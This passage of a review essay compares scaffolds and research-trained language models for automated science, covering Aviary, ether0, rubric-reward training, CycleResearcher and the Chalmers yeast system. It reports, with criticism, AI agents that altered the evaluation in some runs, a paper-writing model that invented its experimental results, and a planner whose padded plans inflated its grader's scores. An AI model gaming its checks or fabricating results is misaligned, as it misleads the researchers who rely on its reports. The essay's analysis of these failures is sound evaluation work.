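The ablations support the claim that orchestration can speed up a search, but not the broader claim about reliable autonomy, because even with a single worker, the system still had separate agents for ideas and experiments, a record of earlier attempts, and rubrics. Neither ablation compared the full system with Claude Code alone on the same problem for the same number of attempts. Claude Code alone might also have gained 20 points, since many of the system's improvements combined techniques that other researchers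 had already published.

A further comparison on this task paired Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex and Kimi K3 with Pi. Kimi K3 reached scores similar to Claude's more quickly and for about 75% less in model charges, even after the researchers excluded runs that had changed the evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions more literally and so never tuned the settings after changing the algorithm, which limited its progress. Lange and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the models. That is plausible given how little the harness mattered in the 70 campaigns, but here the model and harness changed together, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

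### Thin scaffolds and elaborate ones

Fairly consistent evidence shows that replacing one thin scaffold (a plain loop or a general coding harness) with another usually changes the results much less than replacing the model, provided the model can reliably use the scaffold's format. Some models can't, as happened with GPT-OSS on ReAct and with the smaller PaLM models when Yao and colleagues first tested that format. In experiments by Ríos-García and colleagues, longer tool instructions also helped little, changing the average score by no more than 5 points out of 100 in any domain.

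This finding doesn't extend to models working without tools. Both Co-Scientist and ChemCrow did better when tools supplied facts that the model lacked, so a thin scaffold can be essential even if several thin scaffolds work equally well.

The evidence on elaborate scaffolds is much weaker and comes mostly from builders testing one part of their own system. Some parts do seem to help, such as Co-Scientist's revisions, the shared papers in AgentRxiv and ScientistTwo's checking agents. Others, such as debate between agents, may add little beyond extra computation.

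These examples suggest that an elaborate scaffold is most useful when it gives the model information it lacks or checks its claims against code and data. Such checks may matter more than the average score suggests, because an agent that reports a false result can score as well as one that reports a true result. Differences in score would then not show the benefit of a scaffold that catches the error.

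To measure the whole contribution of an elaborate scaffold, researchers would need to run the same model in the full system and in a bare coding harness, with equal budgets and several runs of each. They would also need to score the results on data that neither system had used, and inspect the code as well as the paper. The budgets need to be equal because the money spent on one run of a system as expensive as ScientistTwo could pay for many attempts by a simpler agent.

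## Models trained for research, and how they compare

All the comparisons so far used models as their developers had released them. Fewer groups changed the model itself. The table lists five such projects. Four of them started with general models, and only Galactica was a science model from the start.

| Project | Year | Builder | Starting model | What the training taught the model to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
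| Galactica | 2022 | Meta AI | None | Predict the next token of scientific text |
| Aviary | 2024 | FutureHouse | Llama 3.1 8B; GPT-4o for two simpler tasks | Imitate runs that reached the right answer |
| ether0 | 2025 | FutureHouse | Mistral Small 24B | Give chemical answers that pass a check |
| Rubric rewards | 2025 | Meta and university partners | Qwen3 30B | Write research plans that satisfy a rubric |
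| CycleResearcher | 2024 | Westlake University and partners | Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models | Write papers that a trained reviewer scores highly |

### Galactica: a model of the scientific literature

Meta AI built Galactica to test whether a small, carefully chosen collection of scientific text could replace the large web samples used to train other language models. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from papers. The rest included code, encyclopaedias, protein sequences and chemical formulas. The collections used for GPT-3 and PaLM had at least 300 billion tokens each. Galactica went through its collection several times during training, and its performance continued to improve. The model's documentation, *Galactica 120B* (Meta AI, 2022), lists five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters.

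Galactica did well against the general models of its day. In a test of technical knowledge, it got 68.2% of equations right, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 20.4%, compared with 8.8% for the much larger PaLM-540B. But Galactica's builders had also added worked problems to its training data, with markers that taught it to write out its intermediate steps, so the MATH result reflects this extra preparation as well as the scientific papers.

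Meta released a public demo of Galactica on 15 November 2022, and its developers paused it two days later. In a statement quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), they thanked people for their feedback but gave no reason for the pause. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reports that experts had found the model's output biased and false. The demo had invited people to generate encyclopaedia articles and summaries of papers, where convincing but false text can do more harm than a wrong answer on a test.

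Taylor and colleagues had recognised this risk. They wrote that a model may blend facts when it stores them in its weights, and that even larger models would probably need to retrieve documents for detailed knowledge. PaperQA2 later combined retrieval with general models. Meta kept Galactica available to researchers, and *SciDFM* (2024), which describes a newer science model, compared that model with two sizes of Galactica and with general models such as Llama.

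### Aviary: learning from successful runs

FutureHouse trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to use research tools instead of storing the literature in its weights. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) describes the training and presents software that gives an agent a task, a set of tools and a score. The model trained on two sets of biology questions. SeqQA has textbook-style questions about manipulating DNA, such as how many fragments an enzyme would cut a sequence into. LitQA2 has the questions about obscure findings that FutureHouse had written to test PaperQA2.

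Without training, Llama solved only 1% of the SeqQA tasks, so it had almost no successes to learn from. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,841 successful runs by a larger model. They then used expert iteration, in which the agent repeatedly attempts the training questions and is fine-tuned on its runs that produced correct answers. Eight rounds raised accuracy by another 14 percentage points. Yao and colleagues had done something similar with 3,000 correct ReAct runs, but did not repeat the cycle with the improved model.

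The agent did more than copy the larger model. Its runs became shorter and used the tools in different patterns, although they were less varied. It did better on the training questions than on new ones, so it had partly adapted to those particular questions.

On LitQA2, training raised Llama's accuracy from about 30% to as much as 72% on the held-out questions. In single runs with the same tools, the trained Llama agent scored slightly higher than one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest general model the researchers had tried. But the test had only 49 questions, so the standard error was about 6 percentage points and a small lead could easily be due to chance. When the researchers ran each agent several times and took the majority answer, Claude reached about 89% and Llama scored lower.

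Llama had a clearer advantage on SeqQA, where it beat the Claude agent at every number of votes. It scored 86% with 32 votes and 89% with 945. A run cost about $0.07 with Claude and $0.00066 with Llama, so 32 Llama votes cost about $0.02, less than one Claude run. These prices exclude the cost of training Llama and producing the larger model's demonstrations.

The researchers also used expert iteration to train GPT-4o to look up answers in Wikipedia for HotpotQA, and to solve school math problems with a calculator. Both trained agents did better than untrained agents of the same design. But on the math problems, agents with a calculator did worse than Claude answering directly, perhaps because a series of calculator calls was unlike anything in the models' training data.

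### ether0: chemistry with answers a program can check

FutureHouse moved from imitation to reinforcement learning for ether0. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, 2025) trained Mistral Small 24B on 640,730 problems whose answer is a molecule or a reaction. One task is to make a molecule more soluble in water without changing its core structure. Another is to propose a reaction that makes a given molecule from commercially available chemicals.

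Training had four stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral on 14,021 shortened examples of reasoning by DeepSeek R1. They kept examples with wrong answers, since R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks and the aim was only to teach the style of reasoning.
2. They made seven copies and trained each on one group of related tasks by reinforcement learning. An answer usually earned 1 if it was correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise.
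3. They collected 186,010 good answers from the seven copies and used them, together with the examples from stage 1, to fine-tune a single model.
4. They trained this model on all the tasks together by reinforcement learning, using 384 graphics processors for four days.

The reinforcement learning compared several answers to the same problem and made the better ones more likely. If all the answers were right or all were wrong, the model learned nothing from the comparison. This could happen with up to 90% of the problems in a batch, so the software saved problems that the model sometimes solved and reused them in later batches.

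ether0 was the most accurate model in every category of problem that required a written answer, ahead of both general models such as OpenAI's o1 and models built for chemistry. It also beat four human contractors, who could use drawing software but not search the web. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%. Those questions made up only about 2.5% of its training problems, so its advantage was largest on the kinds of problem it had been trained on most.

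ether0 also learned from relatively little chemical data. On predicting the product of a reaction, it reached 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples. Molecular Transformer, a specialist program trained on nearly 480,000 reactions from another collection, scored 64.1% on the same test. When the researchers retrained that program on ether0's data, it did not exceed 30%. But ether0 had a head start, because Mistral's original training had already given it a broad knowledge of text, probably including some chemistry.

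The automatic checks also had weaknesses. The scoring software checked a proposed synthesis by using Molecular Transformer to predict what the reaction would make. Molecular Transformer gets about a third of test reactions wrong, so the software could reward a synthesis that would fail in the laboratory. During training, ether0 also began to propose molecules with undesirable fragments, and the researchers had to add a bonus for better molecules.

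Training also left ether0 unable to hold a conversation or follow general instructions as Mistral can. Mistral could also call tools, but the researchers did not train ether0 to use them. FutureHouse released ether0's weights, but its own research systems, Robin and Kosmos, run on general models.

Other groups have used the same kind of reinforcement learning for biomedical questions. Narayanan and colleagues cite Med-R1, which answers questions about medical images, and BioReason, which joins a language model to a model of DNA sequences.

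### Rubric rewards: one training loop, step by step

A program can't check whether a research plan is good the way it can check a molecule's formula, so Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used published papers to create a score for plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained separate versions on machine-learning papers, medical papers and preprints from eight quantitative fields. The machine-learning version had 6,872 training goals, one from each paper.

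Llama 4 Maverick first read each paper and wrote up to three research goals, each with a rubric and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the best goal and cut its rubric to ten items. One goal was to design a system that improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools. Its rubric required the system to be fully automatic, as specified in the goal, but also to recognise when further revisions were no longer useful, a requirement that was not in the goal.

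Training then repeated these steps:

1. Qwen receives a goal, without the rubric or the paper, and writes eight plans. It can reason at any length beforehand, but each plan must be no longer than 750 words.
2. A frozen copy of the original Qwen grades the plans. It receives the rubric and the reference solution, and first lists each plan's weaknesses.
3. For every rubric item, the grader checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, including whether it is specific, well justified and efficient. The item counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation.
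4. The software calculates the reward *r*, which is the share of items satisfied, minus 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format.
5. It compares each plan with the other seven by calculating an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
6. It adjusts Qwen's weights to make plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative advantage less likely. The grader's weights stay the same.

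Suppose the eight plans receive rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The best plan has an advantage of 0.3/0.14, or about 2.1, and the worst has about −1.4. The three plans that scored 0.5 have an advantage of zero, so they have no direct effect on the weights. If the best plan had been 800 words long, its reward would have been −0.2, and training would have discouraged it.

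A model can improve by learning from a copy of itself that grades its plans, because grading a plan is easier than writing one. The grader has a list of what a good plan needs, which the planner has to infer from the goal.

The researchers tested the machine-learning version with 25 experts, who compared its plans with those of the original Qwen for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, taking up to 45 minutes. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and gave them an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original's. They found the trained model's plans more rigorous but more complicated, and preferred them in only 36% of comparisons on feasibility and 44% on clarity.

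The grader helps to explain this. During training, it rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4, which had no part in calculating the reward, rated them as less efficient. After about 120 training steps, the grader's overall scores kept rising but Claude's stopped. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. Without Claude's scores, they might have kept training after the plans stopped improving.

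Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, on the reference solutions was a simpler method, but it reduced the share of rubric items the model satisfied from 12.0% to 3.4%. The model picked up the style of the solutions but began to miss requirements stated in the goal. The best version trained with rubric rewards satisfied 29.7%.

The researchers relied on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges to compare the trained Qwen with other companies' models. The trained Qwen matched the much larger Grok 4 on the judges' scores but was well behind GPT-5. The abstract gives a relative improvement of 12–22% over the original Qwen, while the main results give 10–15%. The judges' majority verdict agreed only weakly with the human experts' (a kappa of 0.30), so the ranking of models is less certain than the experts' preference for the trained Qwen over the original.

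Nobody carried out the plans. This matters because judgements of a proposal don't reliably predict its results, as Si and colleagues found. Lange and colleagues have since cited this work, but The Agentic Scientist uses its rubrics only to check experiments, not to train the model.

### CycleResearcher: training a writer against a reviewer

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reviewer and writer models for a system that writes whole papers. They fine-tuned the reviewer, based on Mistral Large 2, on ICLR 2024 papers and their human reviews. They fine-tuned the writers, which had 12, 72 or 123 billion parameters, on more than 12,000 papers from major machine-learning conferences.

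The writer then received the references of a recent paper and wrote three new papers from them. The reviewer scored all three, and training made the writer more likely to produce text like the highest-scoring paper and less likely to produce text like the lowest-scoring one. The researchers repeated this cycle with the improved writer.

The writer invented its experimental results to save time, so the loop rewarded papers that the reviewer found convincing and could not reward experiments that worked.

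The reviewer was the more successful of the two. It predicted 74% of ICLR's decisions correctly, about as many as an individual human reviewer, while the best general model got 53%. Its scores differed from the average of the other reviewers' scores by 0.92 points, compared with 1.16 for a human. That is about 21% less, although the abstract gives 26.89%. Part of the gain may come from averaging, because the model simulates several reviewers and reports their mean score, which varies less than one person's. Its training data also came from the same conference and year as the test papers, so its accuracy may be lower elsewhere.

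The reviewer gave papers by the 12-billion-parameter writer an average score of 5.36 out of 10. Preprints written by humans scored 5.24, accepted conference papers 5.69, and papers from Sakana's first AI Scientist 4.31. Most of the writer's score came from imitating published papers, since the version without reinforcement learning already scored 5.12. The largest writer scored no better than the smallest.

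Three human experts then scored ten papers from each system, giving CycleResearcher an average of 4.8 and the AI Scientist 3.6. The comparison favored CycleResearcher because it could invent whatever results suited its argument, while the AI Scientist had to run experiments and report the actual results.

The scores also show that using an automated reviewer to select papers can inflate the scores it gives them. For the human test, the researchers had CycleResearcher write 100 papers at a time and kept the one its reviewer scored highest. The reviewer gave these papers about 7.0, which was 2.2 points more than the experts did. The gap was only about 0.7 for the AI Scientist, which had not used this reviewer. Agent Laboratory had the same problem when it used an automated reviewer to choose between drafts.

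Weng and colleagues warn against using CycleResearcher to write papers for publication and provide software to detect its output. In the later MLReplicate test, some CycleResearcher papers passed automated review, but human experts rated even these below the standard for acceptance.

### Logic programming for the hypotheses: the Chalmers system

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden combined a language model with an older kind of AI in a system that studies yeast (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*). The project's senior researcher, Ross King, had also led the work on Adam, the robot scientist that reasoned from a logical model of yeast.

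The new system begins with about 60,000 recorded relationships between yeast's traits, physiology and metabolism. It searches them using inductive logic programming, which finds explicit rules that fit many recorded facts. People can read these rules, unlike the weights of a neural network. One rule might link resistance to a drug with growth in a nitrogen-rich medium.

The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the search produced 735 logic programs. Combined with measurements of the small molecules in yeast cells, these gave 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The language model then designed experiments that the laboratory could carry out and translated them into instructions for the robots. Brunnsåker and colleagues say they divided the work this way because language models often struggle with logical structures.

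The researchers chose hypotheses about five amino acids to test. One was that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the experiment did not support the proposed mechanism. They fed the new measurements back into the system, where a statistical model ranked other molecules that might explain resistance. The model identified aminoadipate, which cells use to make lysine. In the next experiment, yeast exposed to formic acid grew about 7% better for each additional millimolar of aminoadipate.

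The system also stores past hypotheses and results in a database for reuse. When it proposed that proline would affect resistance to formic acid, the database already contained relevant measurements from an earlier experiment that had used proline as a control. These measurements contradicted the hypothesis, so the system gave it a lower priority without running another experiment. People still moved sample plates between machines, replenished supplies and set the limits of the research.

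This design differs from an agent that uses a specialist predictor as a tool. In Aviary's protein tasks, for example, the agent can call Rosetta, a program for modelling proteins, to estimate which parts of a protein are likely to clump together. The language model decides whether to call Rosetta and how to use the result, and it could still suggest changes to the protein without Rosetta. At Chalmers, the logic programs supply the hypotheses, so the language model would have nothing to test without them. ether0's training used specialist predictors to grade answers, but the finished model runs without them.

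The yeast results show that the combination can generate and test simple hypotheses and recover from a failed one, but not that logic programming finds better hypotheses than a language model would. To compare the two methods, the laboratory would need to test a matched set of hypotheses from each without knowing which method had produced them.

### Narrow tasks and whole projects

Training clearly helped on narrow tasks. The best evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after training, since both versions have the same size and original knowledge. Llama went from solving 1% of the SeqQA tasks to beating an agent built on a much larger model, and ether0 learned to solve kinds of problems that R1 almost never solved. In both cases, software could easily check thousands of answers.

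How well these gains transfer to other tasks seems to depend on what the training rewarded. ether0 improved at chemistry but lost abilities that an agent needs, such as following general instructions. The research planner's gains transferred more widely. The version that Goel and colleagues trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on the preprints, where it beat the version trained on preprints. However, these scores came from the three general models used as judges, and human experts tested only the machine-learning version.

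There is much less evidence on whole projects. Aviary's agents answered questions, the rubric-trained model wrote plans that nobody carried out, and CycleResearcher made up its data. The Chalmers system completed several rounds of hypothesis and experiment, but the hypotheses came from logic programs, so its success is not evidence for training a language model to do research. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratory tests are slow, costly and only partly informative. A training loop that needs eight scored attempts at every goal would be very hard to run on physical experiments.

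A more direct test is possible in machine learning, where the experiments are programs. Researchers could give plans from the original and the trained Qwen to the same coding agent, with the same budget, and compare the results. They would also need to include a current general model. ether0 was compared with o1 and Aviary with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, and newer general models may now outperform the specialized models even on the tasks those models were trained for.

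## Why most builders used a general model

Most builders of research systems did not train a model for research. FutureHouse trained one, ether0, but still built Robin and Kosmos on general models. Builders who gave reasons for using a general model mostly explained why it was good enough, rather than why a model trained for research would have been worse.

### The builders' own reasons

Google came closest to a direct explanation. Gottweis and colleagues describe Co-Scientist as model-agnostic, which lets it benefit from newer models such as Gemini 3, GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6 "without requiring retraining of the whole agentic framework". Their experiments used Gemini 2.0, so this benefit is a forecast. They also write that the design reflects what language models could do when they built it. Newer models might make some of its agents unnecessary, and the builders would then have to revise the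 scaffold to get the full benefit.

Sakana AI's stated reason for using a general model was breadth. Lu and colleagues contrasted the AI Scientist with earlier automated systems, which covered only part of the scientific process and searched a space that experts had defined in advance. They also thought coding tools had become reliable enough to use. The coding assistant Aider, with the best models, solved 18.9% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software issues. Although this rate was modest, the AI Scientist could retry a failed edit or move on to another idea. In its announcement of the system, Sakana AI also credited recent advances in foundation models, another name for large general models.

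For the later version, Yamada and colleagues picked a model for each job, citing o3's reasoning ability and the low cost of GPT-4o and o4-mini. These reasons support using general models but don't explain why the team didn't train its own. Limited computing power may also have discouraged Sakana from training a model. This is an inference, though Lu and colleagues did cite limited computing power as a reason for keeping their experiments small.

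The following explanation for Agent Laboratory is entirely inferred. Schmidgall and colleagues wanted a tool for researchers with different budgets and computers. Because the tool called existing models, each user could choose a cheaper or a more capable one without paying for training.

FutureHouse's reason is also inferred. Its *What is an AI Scientist?* divides the automation of science into four layers. A person chooses a broad goal, an AI scientist generates and tests hypotheses, and assistants do particular jobs such as literature searches. The bottom layer consists of tools, including predictive models such as AlphaFold. ether0 lost the ability to follow general instructions during training, so it could serve as a tool but not run a project.

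Anthropic and OpenAI use the general models they develop for customers, and again the reason has to be inferred. Much of their research is programming, which is also a major use of their products, so training that makes the product better at coding also helps their research. A separate research model would have to be worth the extra cost.

### Breadth

A research project requires reading, programming, statistics and writing. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, defines an AI scientist as a system that starts from a general direction and produces experimental results, an analysis and a paper. The paper must describe a new discovery and be good enough to pass peer review in its field. FutureHouse acknowledges that no system, including its own, has fully met this standard.

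Suppose a project has four steps that must all succeed, and a general model has an 80% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the whole project succeeds with probability

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

A specialist that succeeds 95% of the time at one step but only 60% at the other three does much worse:

0.95 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.21

But a general model that hands that one step to the specialist does better than either alone:

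0.95 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

Breadth is therefore a good reason to include a general model in the system, but not to use it for every step. Google DeepMind, for example, reports that Co-Scientist can call AlphaFold, a specialized model, as a tool, and the company is testing this in selected collaborations.

Training does not always narrow a model as much as it narrowed ether0, since Goel and colleagues' research planner also seems to have improved on goals outside its own field.

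### Missing records and slow results

A model learning to do research would ideally train on records of research as people carry it out, including the failures. Published papers leave most of this out, which helps to explain why further training on them may add little. It does not explain why a general model would be good at research, because general models also learned from published papers and are affected by the same shortage.

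Laboratories often have unpublished records that could help train models. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a small machine-learning model on failed attempts to make chemical compounds. The model chose conditions for making new vanadium selenites more successfully than experienced chemists did. Research agents also log what they try. Bisht and colleagues propose that agents register every hypothesis in a public database before testing it, which would preserve failures for future training.

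Reinforcement learning also needs a score for every attempt. Software can check a mathematical proof in seconds. For a new material, Bisht and colleagues note, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only an approximate guide to stability, while an attempt to make the material can take months. With eight attempts at each goal, one pass through a set as large as Goel and colleagues' 6,872 machine-learning goals requires

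6,872 × 8 = 54,976 scored attempts

If each attempt were a one-day experiment and a laboratory could run 100 at once, the pass would take about 550 days.

Cost and access to strong models are more likely reasons why Sakana and Agent Laboratory used general models. Slow experiments cannot be the reason, because both ran their experiments as programs that took minutes or hours.

### Closed models and the cost of training

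Most of the strongest models have private weights, so other groups can train them only through a service the developer provides. FutureHouse did this with GPT-4o for two simple tasks, but mainly trained open-weight models. A group that starts from a weaker open model may need much of its training just to catch up with the best closed one.

A group that trains its own model also has to pay for training before its first project. The last stage of ether0's training used 384 graphics processors for four days, or 36,864 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, that is about $74,000. That would pay for about 4,900 papers at the $15 each that Sakana advertised, but only about 20 runs of Google's ScientistTwo at $3,765 each. This estimate leaves out staff time and the earlier stages of training, and a larger model would cost far more to train. Even so, the cost advantage of building only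 a scaffold is much smaller when each run is expensive.

Co-Scientist may have used an unmodified Gemini model because biological experiments are slow and better models were expected. These reasons are more plausible than a lack of access or computing power, since Google owns Gemini's weights and has the computing power to train it further.

### How long a specialist's lead lasts

Suppose a group trains a specialist that is 5 points ahead of the best general model on a capability index, and new general models gain 14 points a year. If L is the lead and g is the yearly gain, the lead lasts

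t = L / g = 5 / 14 ≈ 0.36 years

or about four months. It may last even less time in practice, because general models also improve while the group is training its specialist. If the 5 points are measured against the general models available at the start and training takes three months, general models gain 3.5 points in that time. The specialist is then released with a lead of 1.5 points, which lasts about five or six weeks.

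The calculation assumes that general gains carry over fully to the specialist's task. If only a share *c* of them does, the lead lasts

t = L / (*c* × g)

If half of general models' gains carry over, a lead over them lasts nearly nine months. If a tenth carry over, it lasts about three and a half years, and if none do, general models never catch up. Progress also comes in jumps as new models are released, so a lead can disappear in a day or last through a slow year.

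The evidence that improvements in general models carry over to research agents is mixed. In the AI Scientist, newer models wrote papers that scored higher, but the scores came from Sakana's own automated reviewer. Yamada and colleagues nonetheless take the higher scores as a strong sign that future versions will be substantially more capable.

People judged the papers from Agent Laboratory, and its results allow a small comparison between GPT-4o and the stronger reasoning model o1-preview. The literature review succeeded 60% of the time with GPT-4o and 80% with o1-preview. But human ratings of the experiments were higher with o1-preview on only three of the five research questions, the same on one and lower on another. With so few ratings, these differences may be due to chance.

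Improvements in general models are least likely to help with tasks that depend on data the models never have access to, or on behaviour their training doesn't reward. For example, the unsupported claims that Fei and colleagues found were about as common with stronger models as with weaker ones. Similarly, Google and FutureHouse still treat AlphaFold as a separate tool, even though general language models have improved greatly since its release.

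Replacing the model in a scaffold is also easier than transferring what a specialist model has learned to a new one. In The Agentic Scientist, Lange and colleagues give the ideation agent written conclusions from earlier cycles and tell it to favour directions that looked promising. A different model can read the same notes. A specialist model's training is stored in its weights, so a group that wants to build on a newer model has to train again, which requires access to that model's weights or a training service.

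Scaffolds can become outdated too. Two newer reasoning models came fairly close to Co-Scientist's ratings with far less computation, which suggests that better models can provide some of what a scaffold adds. Replacing a scaffold usually takes fewer resources than retraining a model, but builders still lose part of their work.

### The case against relying on general models

Bisht and colleagues accept that current agents can help scientists but argue that these agents are not built for autonomous discovery. Their argument covers the natural sciences but excludes mathematics, where software can check the answer. They think larger models and better scaffolds will not be enough, because the main problems come from how developers train and use the models.

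One problem is tacit knowledge, which researchers acquire through practice and rarely write down. Bisht and colleagues use the example of solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid in lithium batteries. An experienced researcher may know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted substances, or which conductivity readings are distorted by the shape of the sample. A web search can't find this knowledge if nobody has published it, and a specialist model trained on papers would lack it too. Bisht and colleagues therefore suggest training on videos of laboratory work with comments from experienced researchers, though they acknowledge that these would be expensive to make.

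Their other main objection is that general models have too narrow a range of ideas. Developers usually finish training a model by rewarding answers that people prefer, which Bisht and colleagues argue favours familiar ideas. To look for this effect, they gave 12 models from four companies 50 materials-science papers and 52 biology papers. Each model wrote ten new hypotheses about every paper. Software converted the meaning of each hypothesis into a list of numbers, or vector, and the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between these vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

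They also estimated the number of distinct ideas in a set of hypotheses with the Vendi score:

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, divided by the number of hypotheses. Ten identical hypotheses have a score of 1, and ten with no similarity have a score of 10.

| Measure | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, same model and paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
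| Similarity, same paper but models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Similarity, different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Distinct ideas among ten from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas among ten from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Distinct ideas among ten about different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Using ten models instead of one added less than one distinct idea. This is good evidence that different models propose similar hypotheses, but it doesn't show why. The experiment didn't include models that hadn't yet gone through preference training, or human scientists, for comparison. The prompt also required each hypothesis to address a gap identified in the paper, which would probably make human answers more alike too. Bisht and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with their explanation.

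A specialized model would not necessarily have a wider range of ideas. When FutureHouse trained Llama in the Aviary project, the model's runs became less varied. Bisht and colleagues instead recommend changing preference training so that a model reflects the full range of experts' answers, not just the most popular ones.

They also argue that critics and rankings can only choose among ideas the model already tends to produce. The objection is reasonable for a tournament such as Co-Scientist's, but it applies less to systems that add new measurements. Kosmos, for example, arrived at its hypothesis about ageing neurons after its own analyses showed which genes became less active.

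Another objection to using a general model is that models have to learn the habits of scientific reasoning during training, but if training can instil these habits, it could do so in a general model too. Bisht and colleagues point out that scientists spend years learning to ask what the evidence would look like if their hypothesis were wrong. Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that scaffold engineering alone could not repair their agents' reasoning, although they tested only two minimal scaffolds. Both points are arguments for changing how developers train models, not for limiting a model to one science.

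Bisht and colleagues suggest giving models the necessary practice by training them with simulators of molecules and other physical systems, which can score attempts much faster than a laboratory. They cite a study in which training on simulated data improved a model's performance on Physics Olympiad problems. But a simulator can leave out what matters in practice. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures using a computed measure of stability. Bisht and colleagues report that two materials scientists assessed its proposals and found that the overwhelming majority were not new, could not be made with current technology or had no practical use.

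Another of their proposals would change the scaffold instead of the model. The system would keep an explicit record of its hypotheses and how strongly it believed each one, and update the record after every experiment. Suppose a hypothesis has a 60% chance of being true, and an experiment gives a result that would occur 20% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The new probability is

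(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%

A scaffold could require this update even if the model tended to ignore unwelcome results. The model would still have to estimate the probabilities sensibly, and people or other software would have to check its estimates.

### Whether research needs a general model

The builders' choices suggest that a general model was the cheapest way to get a system that could attempt every step, but they do not show that research needs one. In 2024 a small group could pay for access to a model that already read papers, wrote code and drafted text. To train its own model with the same range of skills, the group would have needed data, computing power and a way to score research.

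The evidence also doesn't show that specialized models would have done as well, since they have succeeded mainly on narrow tasks. A fair comparison would run three models in the same scaffold on new projects: an open-weight model, a copy of it trained on records of complete research projects, and a current closed model. Researchers would have to count the cost of training as well as of each run, and repeat the test when new general models appeared.

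Some builders plan to do more training. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human and experimental feedback could improve Co-Scientist's hypotheses. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes the company's work on self-improving AI, including a 2024 project in which a language model wrote a new algorithm for preference training. The Decoder reports that Sakana's roadmap begins with models designed from the start for open-ended agent tasks instead of chat. Such models would specialise in agent work rather than a particular science, so they could still be general.
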